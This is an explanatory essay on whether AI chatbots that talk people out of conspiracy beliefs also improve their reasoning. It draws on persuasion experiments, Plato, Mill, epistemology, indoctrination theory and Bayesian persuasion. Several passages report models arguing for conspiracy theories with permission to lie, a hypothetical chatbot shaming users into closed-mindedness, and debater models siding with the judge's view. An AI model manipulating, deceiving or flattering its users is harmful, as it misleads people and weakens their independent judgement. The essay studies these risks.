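# AI persuasion that corrects beliefs without improving reasoning

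## What does it mean to change a belief without improving reasoning?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do, usually through a written conversation with a chatbot. Research on it grew quickly after 2024, when experiments showed that a short conversation could weaken beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, that many psychologists had thought almost impossible to change. Such a correction improves one belief, but it does not necessarily improve the person's reasoning quality, meaning how well they weigh evidence and arguments.

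Suppose a person who is 80% sure that NASA faked the Moon landings spends ten minutes reading a chatbot's replies to their questions about the photographs, the flag and the rock samples, and leaves 40% sure. The landings happened, so the new belief is closer to the truth. But someone who had weighed all the evidence would end up near zero, so the drop to 40% does not by itself show that the person weighed any of it carefully.

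### What may have changed in ten minutes

The conversation may have changed the person's belief about the landings, their understanding of the reasons for and against that belief, or their ability to judge new claims without help. These often change together, but they don't have to.

A person's belief can change while their reasoning stays the same. Suppose someone who thinks the Moon landing was faked skims a chatbot's replies, notices how much it appears to know, and concludes that it is probably right. The next day, they can't explain why the flag seemed to wave, and they judge a new rumour about a vaccine or an election exactly as they would have before. Their belief can even become more accurate while their grasp of the reasons gets worse, if a bad argument or an invented fact led them to the right conclusion.

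A person can also understand the evidence better without changing their belief. The believer might learn that the lunar photographs show no stars because the astronauts set their cameras for a brightly sunlit surface, and stop using the missing stars as an argument. If the 80% rested mostly on distrust of the American government during the Cold War, it may stay at 80%. Someone who never doubted the landings can learn the same fact and keep the same belief, but defend it a little better.

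People don't automatically revisit old beliefs when they learn a new skill. Someone might take a course on checking sources and judge next month's headlines better without reconsidering what they believe about the Moon. Beliefs can also improve without the skill improving. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged news items more accurately while an AI was helping them, but by the end they were less accurate when judging new items on their own. The study is small, but it shows why we shouldn't infer people's skill from the accuracy of their beliefs.

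### The chatbot and the experiment

Such a chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that writes text in reply to text. Developers train the model to predict patterns in how people use language, using an enormous quantity of writing, often hundreds of billions of words or more, as Jones and Bergen (2024) explain in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They then train it further on how people react to its output. In use, the model composes each reply from the conversation so far and from background instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see. An operator can ask the model, in a sentence or two, to argue that the landings were real or that they were faked.

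Most of the evidence comes from one experimental format, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. An LLM condensed their answer into a single statement, which they rated from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade each participant that the theory was wrong, and had given it the participant's reasons and starting rating.

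The belief change is the difference between a person's two ratings, which is 40 points for the Moon-landing believer. That figure alone proves little about the conversation's effect, because people who give a high rating once tend to give a somewhat less extreme one the next time, whatever happens in between. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group. In the 2024 experiments, the control group also chatted with the AI, but about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. The effect of the persuasion is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually after a statistical adjustment for initial ratings. Because this is an average, it doesn't show how much the conversation changed any one person's belief, and no experiment can show what this particular believer's final rating would have been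 after a ten-minute control conversation.

The choice of control group also determines what the measured effect means. If the control group chats about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters, the comparison measures the effect of the whole argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instead gave the control group cards with one-sided information, so their comparison measures what talking to a model adds beyond reading that information.

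The Moon-landing believer's fall from 80 to 40 is more than twice the average effect in either of the two experiments that Costello and colleagues reported in 2024. People who discussed their theory with the AI lowered their belief by an average of 16.8 points more than the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. Still, 27.4% of those who argued with the AI in the first experiment finished below the midpoint of the scale, as this believer did, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

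Even the belief itself is hard to measure, because the LLM wrote each statement from what the participant had said and often included the participant's evidence. A believer might rate "NASA faked the landings, as the waving flag shows" much lower after learning that a horizontal rod held the flag out, but still think that NASA faked the landings. To check for this, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had some participants rate a version without the evidence. Those ratings also fell, so participants were doing more than conceding particular pieces of evidence.

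### Persuading, informing, manipulating, deferring

Researchers use "persuasion" in a wide sense and a narrow one. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adopts the wide sense, in which persuasion is any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in principle resist. This excludes threats and force. It includes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents the facts, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. In the narrow sense, only giving reasons counts as persuasion, and manipulation is its opposite.

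The wide sense suits experiments better. As Jones and Bergen point out, people and AI systems told to change someone's mind will probably use a mixture of methods, and there may be no sharp line between them. A chatbot could describe the lunar rock samples accurately and add that only gullible people still believe in the hoax. It could also cite only true facts, chosen selectively. Philosophers also disagree about how to define manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys accounts that define it as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery or as pressure.

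Informing means supplying facts and arguments without aiming to bring the listener to a particular conclusion. The text may be much the same as in rational persuasion. In one condition of the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues told the model to provide relevant facts and counterarguments but to inform participants rather than persuade them, and the conversations still changed beliefs. The aim matters, though, because a speaker who wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion has a motive to leave out whatever counts against it.

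Deference, unlike persuading, informing or manipulating, is something the listener does. It means believing a claim because a source says so, without weighing the reasons. In the Moon-landing case, a chatbot can present excellent evidence to someone who ignores it and trusts the chatbot. Researchers can look for deference by holding the conversation constant and changing what people think they are talking to. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which everyone talked to ChatGPT, but some believed they were talking to a human expert or a layperson. The expert label increased belief change and the ChatGPT label did not. This suggests that people didn't change their minds because of a special respect for AI, but it cannot show how closely they followed the arguments.

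Deference is also ordinary. Most people who accept that astronauts walked on the Moon have never examined the evidence. They accept it because they learned it from teachers, books and museums.

### Why belief change alone became the measure

People have always argued each other out of mistakes, usually without anyone asking whether the person who changed their mind had become better at reasoning. Chatbots can do this on a larger scale. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 different models. Their attitudes shifted by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Simon also cites an estimate that persuading one voter with an LLM costs between $48 and $75, including the expense of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional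 campaigning. Simon thinks that getting people's attention will remain the harder part of persuasion.

Some of that attention may come from platforms people already use. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), David Rand, a co-author of the debunking experiments, said such bots were coming soon to X and Facebook, where other readers of a post would also see the correction. People also ask chatbots directly whether a headline, a photograph or a medical claim is genuine.

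Studies of AI persuasion usually measure success by belief change, for good reasons. Ratings take seconds to collect, work for any topic, and allow comparison between models. Akbulut and colleagues noted that earlier experiments had measured changes in belief but not behaviour, so they added tasks in which participants could commit money. Measuring behaviour is useful, but it does not reveal reasoning, since people can act as readily on a belief they have merely accepted as on one they have thought through. A study has to ask people for the reasons behind a belief to find out whether they understand them, and test people on new claims without the AI to assess their judgment. A study that does neither will record the same rating of 40 for a believer who has understood the case for the landings and for one who has simply given in.

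### Whether the correction is good news

Many people will feel that correcting an error is a gain however it happens. False beliefs do much of their harm through the actions they lead to. Someone who is talked out of a mistaken fear of a vaccine and gets the injection is protected, even if they cannot explain how the vaccine works. It would also be strange to hold a former conspiracy believer to a standard of understanding that their neighbours have never met. The gain can also last, as in the first of the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, where the fall in conspiracy belief had not faded two months later.

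Some researchers go further and argue that these corrections come about through reasoning and are therefore encouraging in themselves. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Thomas Costello took the results as grounds for optimism about people's willingness to update their beliefs when they meet good arguments. The psychologist Tom Stafford makes a similar case in *Language models are persuasive*, citing two large studies of political persuasion in which most of the effect came from evidence and argument rather than psychological tricks. Stafford accepts that someone may persuade people against the facts for a while, but expects the case that best fits the truth to have the advantage, partly because people will stop trusting models that mislead them.

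The opposing intuition is that anyone who can be talked into a truth can be talked into a falsehood by the same means. Its best-known statement is probably Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. Alexander calls a method of winning arguments symmetric if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. His examples include violence, rhetoric and well-made documentaries. He considers logical debate, at its best, asymmetric, because the side with the truth can produce better evidence. Someone who wins by a symmetric method has won "by coincidence", because the other side might have had, say, a better film-maker.

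On this view, the important question about the Moon-landing conversation is whether the same chatbot, given different instructions, could have moved a doubter from 40 to 80. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it, with permission to lie. In their first experiment, belief fell by an average of 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. But shifts of 40 points or more, as large as the Moon-landing believer's, occurred in 16% of the first group and 7% of the second.

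Both sides can agree that 40% is better than 80%. Alexander is willing to win by coincidence when he can, and objects only to treating it as a long-term solution, which he thinks requires teaching people to tell truth from falsehood themselves. The two sides disagree about how many of the person's beliefs to consider. This one belief has improved, but the accuracy of all the beliefs the person will form over the next ten years depends partly on who else will be talking to them and whether they could tell an honest persuader from a dishonest one.

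## Is a true belief worth less when its holder cannot defend it?

Suppose the person who believed the Moon landings were faked had given a second rating of 2 instead of 40. They would now correctly believe that astronauts walked on the Moon, but they couldn't say what was wrong with the arguments that used to convince them otherwise. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about what, if anything, such a belief lacks.

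### Plato on true opinion

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larissa from having walked it with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about the way. Both lead their travellers to the city, so Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. Meno objects that someone with only an opinion will sometimes go wrong. Socrates replies that they will go right as long as their opinion stays right.

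Socrates values knowledge above true opinion because knowledge is more likely to last. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures ran away unless their owners tied them down. A true opinion is as useful as knowledge while a person holds it, but people tend to lose it unless they tie it down with "causal reasoning", by working out why it is true. If a stranger wrongly insists that the road to Larissa turns left at the river, a guide who has walked the road will ignore him, but a guide who merely has a correct opinion about the route may give in.

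This is partly a prediction that people lose true opinions more easily than knowledge, and that prediction does not always hold. The corrections Costello and colleagues measured did not fade over two months, and people often cling hardest to beliefs they have never examined.

In Plato's *Gorgias* (Perseus Digital Library), Socrates gets the orator Gorgias to agree that belief can be false but knowledge cannot, so the two must differ. Persuasion can therefore produce knowledge or only belief, and Gorgias concedes that oratory in courts and assemblies produces only belief. Socrates adds that no speaker could teach a crowd about such important matters in a short time. A chatbot's operator doesn't have that excuse, because the chatbot can talk to one person for as long as that person likes.

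In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), Gorgias makes a good case for persuasion without teaching. He says he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when their doctors could not. These patients got their treatment without learning any medicine. Socrates answers that an orator is more convincing than a doctor only to people who know nothing about medicine, and that the orator needs no medical knowledge, only a way of seeming to know more than those who have it. Patients who took the right medicine on Gorgias's word would presumably have taken the wrong one if he had recommended it.

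### Mill's dead dogma

John Stuart Mill thought a true belief was worth less if its holder had never examined it, even if they never gave it up. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that people who never discuss a true opinion will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Like Plato, he expects such beliefs to collapse at the first plausible objection. Even if the belief survives every argument as a prejudice, he says, its holder does not know the truth and has only one more superstition, which happens to be correct. He adds that people may in time forget what the opinion means and remember only the words.

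As a remedy, Mill says people should be able to answer at least the common objections to their beliefs on important subjects. They should also hear those objections from people who believe them, because a teacher who reports the other side in order to refute it won't present it as convincingly. Mill exempts mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, but not science, where another explanation of the same facts is always possible and a person has to know why it fails.

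By this standard, someone who used to believe the Moon landings were faked may be better placed than people who never doubted the landings. The former believer held the opposing view in earnest and knows its best arguments, and the debunking conversations that Costello and colleagues designed start from those arguments. The former believer may still not know what refutes them, but many people who never doubted the landings don't know the arguments on either side.

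Mill also considers the reply that ordinary people need not answer every clever objection so long as somebody can. He grants this for the sake of argument, but says that those who do answer must face the objections in their strongest form, which they can do only where others are free to state them. This is a good defence of public debate, though it does not establish that everyone must take part in it.

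### How easily could the belief have been wrong?

Plato and Mill cared whether the believer understood the reasons for a belief. Since the 1970s, many philosophers of knowledge have focused instead on how the belief is connected to the fact. Someone who decides by coin toss that the moon landings happened has a true belief, but nobody would call it knowledge.

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed a condition that philosophers now call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if its holder, using the same method, would not believe the claim if it were false. To apply the condition, we imagine a situation where the claim is false but everything else is as close as possible to reality, and work out what the person would believe there.

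The Moon-landing believer could be talking to either of two chatbots, and would trust either one. The reliable chatbot argues for whatever the evidence supports. The unreliable one argues for whatever its operator tells it to, equally well on either side, and today it has been told to argue that the landings were real. If the Apollo programme had failed and nobody had reached the Moon, the reliable chatbot would have said so and the person would not have believed in the landings, so a belief that came from it is sensitive. The unreliable chatbot would still have convinced them that the landings happened, so a belief that came from it is true but not sensitive.

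Sensitivity has an odd consequence, though. If NASA had faked the landings, it would presumably have done so well enough to fool historians, and even the reliable chatbot would have relied on the fake records. So the belief that the landings happened can be sensitive while the belief that NASA did not fake them is not, although the first plainly implies the second. Nozick accepted consequences of this kind, but many philosophers could not. Ernest Sosa also pointed out that sensitivity rules out some ordinary knowledge. A man who drops a rubbish bag down a chute knows that it will soon be in the basement, yet if it had snagged, he would still believe that it was on its way there.

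Sosa and others preferred a condition called safety, which requires that the belief, formed the way it was, could not easily have been false. The belief about the rubbish bag is safe because bags hardly ever snag. But the simplest version of safety is too easy to satisfy for a belief in the Moon landings. Nothing that happened this afternoon could change what happened in 1969, so the belief would be safe even if it came from a coin toss. Duncan Pritchard and others therefore also consider whether the same method could easily have produced a different, false belief.

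In this version, trusting the chatbot is safe only if it is reliable. If the operator had given it a different instruction, the same person would have left convinced that NASA filmed the Moon landings in a studio. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues that came close to this case, a model raised or lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories depending on its instructions.

Neither safety nor sensitivity requires a person to be able to defend the belief. Someone who defers to a reliable source can meet both conditions without being able to answer a single objection. Safety depends on the listener as well as the persuader, so someone who weighs arguments well can come away from the unreliable chatbot with a safe belief if they would have seen through its case for the hoax.

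The listener may not know which kind of chatbot they are using. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, points out that no single figure describes a chatbot's reliability, because reliability varies with the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers change the models between conversations. Today's models make fewer mistakes than the 2024 models Magnus described, but a lower error rate doesn't remove this problem.

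The ability to defend a belief becomes valuable when its holder starts to doubt the source. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, examine the accusation that someone holds a belief only because of their upbringing. Their example is a minister in 1880s New York who preaches against votes for women, and whose seminary teachers had punished him for sympathizing with a feminist book. They argue that the accusation should lower his confidence if it reveals indoctrination, which they consider a method that tends to produce false beliefs. LSE's *The Origin of Belief*, a shorter version of their argument, adds that it is generally irrational to think you were lucky enough to get true beliefs from such a method.

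A chatbot that argues for either side on request may be right half the time. But someone who believes in the Moon landings only because the chatbot argued for them loses their reason for the belief when they learn it would also have argued the opposite. Someone who understood its explanation of why no stars appear in the Moon photographs can check that explanation with a photographer and keep the belief.

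### Knowing that and understanding why

A student can know a physics formula without understanding why it has one constant rather than another, to take an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014). The philosopher Alison Hills has tried to say exactly what such a student lacks. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes understanding why something is so as a set of six abilities. Hills developed the account for moral claims, but it also fits the lunar photographs. A person who understands why they show no stars can:

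- follow someone else's explanation that the astronauts set their cameras for a brightly lit surface
- give that explanation in their own words
- work out from the camera settings that stars would not appear
- work out something similar in a similar case, such as a photograph of a floodlit stadium at night
- give the camera settings as the reason when someone mentions the missing stars
- give the right reason in the similar case.

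A person can have a debunking conversation using only the first of these abilities. Hills compares understanding to practical know-how, such as riding a bicycle, which people need to practice and rarely pick up just from being told.

The two abilities that involve similar cases are a modest form of transfer, meaning improvement on new claims that the persuader never discussed. They help only with claims that resemble the original one, so knowing about camera exposure helps someone judge the next odd photograph but not a rumour about a vaccine.

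Hills thinks understanding matters most in ethics. It seems fine to take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but strange to take their word that eating animals is wrong and think no further about it. Hills explains this through morally worthy action, which is doing the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

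Several philosophers disagree, and Hills's article gives their arguments. Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and ought to believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist. Julia Markovits compares following moral advice to taking a medicine because a doctor recommended it, which seems to be doing the right thing for a good reason. Paulina Sliwa argues that the strangeness comes from other features of the examples. Some involve people who are ignorant of basic moral truths or seem to be avoiding responsibility, and others involve questions so disputed that no reliable adviser is available.

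Robert Howell worries that a judgement someone accepts on trust may stay isolated from the rest of what they think and feel. This can happen with facts as well. The former moon-hoax believer might accept that the landings happened and still assume that NASA lies about everything else. Hills replies that this need not happen, and that trusting a reliable person can be the first step towards a more connected set of beliefs.

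Deference can be less than ideal without being bad, though its critics easily move from the first claim to the second. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, accepts that another person's word gives us knowledge at best, and never understanding, but argues that ignoring it would not help us understand more. This seems right, because the person who has only been told the truth about the Moon is no further from understanding it than before, unless being told makes them stop trying to understand.

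### Can teaching the truth be indoctrination?

Philosophers of education have debated a similar problem in schools. *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) explains that some theories define indoctrination by what teachers teach, some by how they teach it, and some by its effect on students. The truth of what was taught is a defence against the charge of indoctrination only under the first kind of theory, and even then it is a weak one, because reasonable people disagree about which political and religious doctrines are true.

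I. A. Snook held that teachers indoctrinate if they intend pupils to believe something "regardless of the evidence", a definition that Burtt (2007) quotes and criticises in *Intention Is Not Enough*. By this definition, someone could indoctrinate children into a true belief, such as that the Earth is round. Many ordinary teachers, however, would not count as indoctrinating, because they have no such intention. Beddor (2023) imagines one who teaches a pupil that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. If the pupil believes it uncritically, the teacher did not intend that, and it seems wrong to say that the teacher indoctrinated the pupil.

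But Beddor and Burtt think people can indoctrinate without meaning to. Burtt describes a teacher so sure of a religious view that they expect all possible evidence to support it. The teacher presents reasons they sincerely think are good, and the pupils end up unable to take contrary evidence seriously. For a chatbot, the relevant intention would be the operator's. An operator who asks for the lowest possible belief rating by any means comes close to meeting Snook's definition, even when the belief is false.

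In a passage quoted in Dahlbeck's *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines* (2021), Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena say that a person believes something closed-mindedly if excessive emotional attachment to its truth makes them unable or unwilling to give contrary reasons their due. They accept that indoctrinating people with truths is better than indoctrinating them with falsehoods, but question whether that makes indoctrination a neutral tool, good or bad depending on its use. Harvey Siegel's description of indoctrination as a "cognitive straightjacket", also in Dahlbeck's article, explains why it might not be. Whether the belief is true or false, the person cannot question it and does not notice that they cannot.

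Closed-mindedness is different from being unable to defend a belief. Battaly (2018) defines it as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant alternatives, and notes that people can be closed-minded about truths. Someone with nothing to say in favour of the Moon landings may still be willing to hear the case against them. Closed-minded people can also be well prepared to defend their beliefs. Callan and Arena, quoted by Ranalli, observe that indoctrinators often teach their pupils arguments and rebuttals. Those pupils could pass Mill's test of answering common objections without reconsidering anything. Asking people to repeat the evidence after a debunking conversation would therefore not show whether they had become more open-minded.

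A persuader can make someone closed-minded without saying anything false about the subject. Ranalli's *Closed-minded belief and indoctrination* (2022) traces indoctrination to content that includes a warning that anyone who seriously considers the alternatives is doing something wrong. A chatbot would give such a warning if it told someone the truth about the moon landings but added that decent people don't listen to hoax theories. That person would come away with a true belief and a motive not to listen the next time someone disputes it.

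Some closed-mindedness may do no harm. Ranalli doubts that people do anything wrong by refusing to take climate change denial seriously, and suggests that teaching children flat-Earth arguments could mislead them into thinking there is a serious debate. Burtt offers a sensible way to separate harmless cases from harmful ones. Teaching involves "an extended relationship rather than a brief encounter", so Burtt would call it indoctrination when it tends to give students a lasting habit of believing things without evidence. By that test, a ten-minute conversation that talks someone out of believing in a Moon hoax is hardly indoctrination, even if the person simply gave in, but years of accepting every answer from one chatbot might be, even if all the answers were true.

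### The case for deference

Defenders of deference think these criticisms rest on an unrealistic picture of how people know things. People know their own date of birth, the population of China and what is in their medicine because somebody told them. Scientists depend on others in the same way. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, whose work required more time and more kinds of expertise than any one of them had. If knowing the result required being able to defend every part of it, not even its authors knew it. Dahlbeck makes the related objection to Siegel that other people's ideas both limit and enable everyone's thinking, so all of us already wear a straitjacket of some kind.

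Deferring can also be the most rational thing to do. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons rather than add to them.

Suppose a source is right about 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a person judging alone is right about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on about 320. The source will be right about 285 of those and the person about 35. Unless the person can pick out those 35, each time they overrule the source they are more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. If they overrule it every time they disagree, they will be right about 70% of the time, the same as if they had never consulted it.

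Deference can even protect people from bad arguments. A clever denier of the Moon landings will know more about lunar photography than almost anyone they meet. Someone who insists on answering every objection themselves may lose that argument and change their mind, while someone who says "I can't answer that, but I expect a space historian could" will keep a true belief. Mill would call that belief a prejudice, though it rests on an accurate judgement about who is likely to be right.

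All this depends on choosing the right source. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman lists what a non-expert can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. A person who defers on these grounds is still reasoning, but about people and institutions. Chatbots make some of this harder. Magnus notes that when a person writes like an expert, it is a fair sign that they are one, because people usually pick up some knowledge of a subject as they learn its language. A chatbot can write in an expert's style whether or not what it writes is true.

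Zagzebski's argument therefore supports accepting a chatbot's claims about space history when a person has good grounds to think it is reliable on that subject, but not when they give in because they are tired or because the replies are long and polished.

### Where each argument holds

Deference works best on factual questions that have recognised experts. Most people have no better way to find out whether a vaccine is safe than to ask those who have studied it. Deference works less well on whether a government should make the vaccine compulsory, because there are no agreed experts on that question and, if Hills is right, people should act on the reasons themselves rather than on someone else's word. But Sliwa's argument suggests that disagreement matters more than the difference between facts and values. It is riskier to accept a disputed economic forecast on trust than to accept on trust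 that slavery was wrong.

Understanding takes time, so whether it is worth acquiring also depends on how often a person will face the same kind of question. A traveller who is going to Larissa once needs only the right directions. Spending an hour learning to check photographs is worthwhile for someone who sees several suspicious ones a week, but not for someone who sees only one. Even the frequent viewer can skip that hour if a reliable source is available whenever they need it. The decline in unaided judgement that Rani, Danry and colleagues found therefore matters only if people will sometimes have to judge without help.

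The choice is more complicated when the evidence can change. The case for the Moon landings will probably look much the same in thirty years, so a person who was right to accept it once can safely forget why. But a flu vaccine that matches this winter's viruses may not match next winter's. Someone who knows that its protection depends on the match will know to ask again. Someone who trusts their doctor and asks every year will do just as well, and better than a person who understood the science a decade ago and has not checked since. The risk is to someone who heard the right answer once, never learned what it depended on, and sees no reason to ask again.

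## Is being convinced by an argument evidence that it is true?

When a chatbot convinces someone that astronauts walked on the Moon, that person learns some facts about cameras, flags and rock samples, and also learns that the chatbot's argument was enough to convince them. If they know too little about photography to check the explanation, they may have only the fact that it convinced them to rely on. That fact is evidence that the claim is true only if an argument for a false claim would have been less likely to convince them.

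### Working it out with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the part of probability theory that governs how evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1. For a listener who has just found an argument convincing, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × P(convinced if true) / P(convinced if false)

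P(convinced if true) is the probability that the listener would be convinced if the claim were true, and P(convinced if false) is the probability if it were false. Statisticians call the first divided by the second a likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds that the claim is true stay the same, however convinced the listener feels.

Suppose someone hears arguments for 1,000 claims, half of them true. Arguments for true claims convince them half the time, and arguments for false claims convince them one time in ten, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. They will accept 250 true claims and 50 false ones. Since 83% of the claims they accept are true, being convinced should raise their confidence in a claim from 50% to 83%.

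Suppose the same person listens to a much better persuader, which succeeds with 80% of true claims and 70% of false ones. They will accept 400 true claims and 350 false ones, so only 53% of what they accept is true. They accept more true claims than before, but also seven times as many false ones, and being convinced is now almost useless as a guide to whether a claim is true. The table adds a persuader that hardly ever fails.

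| Convinced if true | Convinced if false | Likelihood ratio | Chance the claim is true if convinced | Chance the claim is true if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 51% | 25% |

If a persuader almost always succeeds, whether its claim is true or false, being convinced by it is almost no evidence that the claim is true. Its rare failures are more informative, because it must have had an unusually weak case when it failed.

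A persuader's skill weakens this kind of evidence only if it extends to false claims, but then no amount of skill with true claims can make up for it. If a persuader convinces people of 70% of the false claims it argues for, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, because it can't convince them of more than 100% of the true ones. Being convinced by it can therefore justify raising a belief from 50% to at most 59%. Being convinced by a persuader that always succeeded with true claims and rarely with false ones would be better evidence than being convinced by most human experts.

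The ratio also depends on the listener and the subject. A mathematician who checks a short proof line by line will seldom accept a false one, but may be easy to fool about lunar photography. Nobody knows their own ratio exactly, but experiments give a rough idea. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that shifts of 40 points or more were about 2.3 times as common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory as when it argued for one, so that would be the ratio for shifts of that size.

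### When every argument succeeds

If a chatbot could convince everyone of whatever it argued for, finding its argument convincing would not help a listener judge whether the claim was true, though knowing which side it chose might. If it takes the true side nine times out of ten, the likelihood ratio for its choice is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and someone who started at 50% should end at 90%. A listener who does this is deferring to the chatbot, and could reach the same 90% without hearing the argument by asking which side it is on.

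People already use this kind of evidence about each other. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's case against AI-written emails and journal submissions. Schwitzgebel says that when a human expert writes out an argument for a view, that is evidence that the view is worth thinking about, and better evidence than the same text from an LLM. An expert has limited time and presumably won't spend fifty hours on an idea that seems hopeless, whereas a model can write one up in a minute.

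However, human persuaders don't always choose their side because they think it is true. We don't treat a defence lawyer's willingness to defend a client as evidence that the client is innocent. In *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna compares chatbots to the Sophists, paid teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece, because a chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, depending on the request. McKenna considers the objection that human persuaders have "skin in the game", since they are committed to what they say, or at least to appearing so. But people with something at stake also have a reason to lie, so a persuader with nothing at stake isn't clearly worse.

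What a listener can learn from the side a chatbot takes depends on who chose that side. If the operator chose it, it shows what the operator wants people to believe, while a case that NASA faked the Moon landings, written at a user's request, shows only what the user asked for. Even a model that chooses for itself may be responding to its audience. In experiments described in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), researchers recorded models' opinions and then let them choose a position to defend before a judge who disagreed with them. The models tended to choose the judge's position, so when such a model agrees with a listener, its answer mostly reflects the listener's own opinion.

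The same experiments are a reason to be careful about judging a case by how well someone argues it. Models were more persuasive when defending positions that matched their recorded opinions, but in direct comparisons, arguments against those opinions tended to get higher quality ratings.

### A rational judge can still be steered

The listeners discussed so far could be fooled, but a persuader can also sway a listener who knows the persuader's motives and makes every inference correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

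The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, and the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge regards a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. (In the model, she does what the prosecutor wants when the two are equally likely.) She would acquit everyone if she had no evidence, and convict only the guilty 30% if she had complete evidence.

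The prosecutor decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full outcome truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation. His best plan is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3 out of 7 innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The investigation implicates all 30, along with 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of the 60 implicated defendants are innocent, so she puts each one's probability of guilt at 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

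The judge is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, or 70% of the total. She would also have been right 70% of the time if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everybody. His investigation gave her real information, with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, but he designed it so that only he benefited.

A listener who updates correctly and understands how the persuader selects evidence can't expect to make worse decisions by listening, so the judge's reasoning does protect her to that extent. Her average belief doesn't change either. She assigns a 50% chance of guilt to 60 defendants and zero to the other 40, which averages out at the original 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that correct reasoning constrains only this average. The persuader can produce any distribution of beliefs with that average, and he can gain from doing so whenever the listener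 wouldn't already do what he wants and a slight change of belief wouldn't alter her decision.

Most people who talk to a chatbot are in a weaker position than the judge. No law requires the chatbot to report everything it could have mentioned, and its users rarely know what instructions it has. A listener who understood a persuader's methods would not, on average, become more confident in false claims after listening to it. Yet participants in the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues became more confident in conspiracy theories when the model argued for those theories. These participants must have overestimated the model's honesty, misjudged its arguments, or both.

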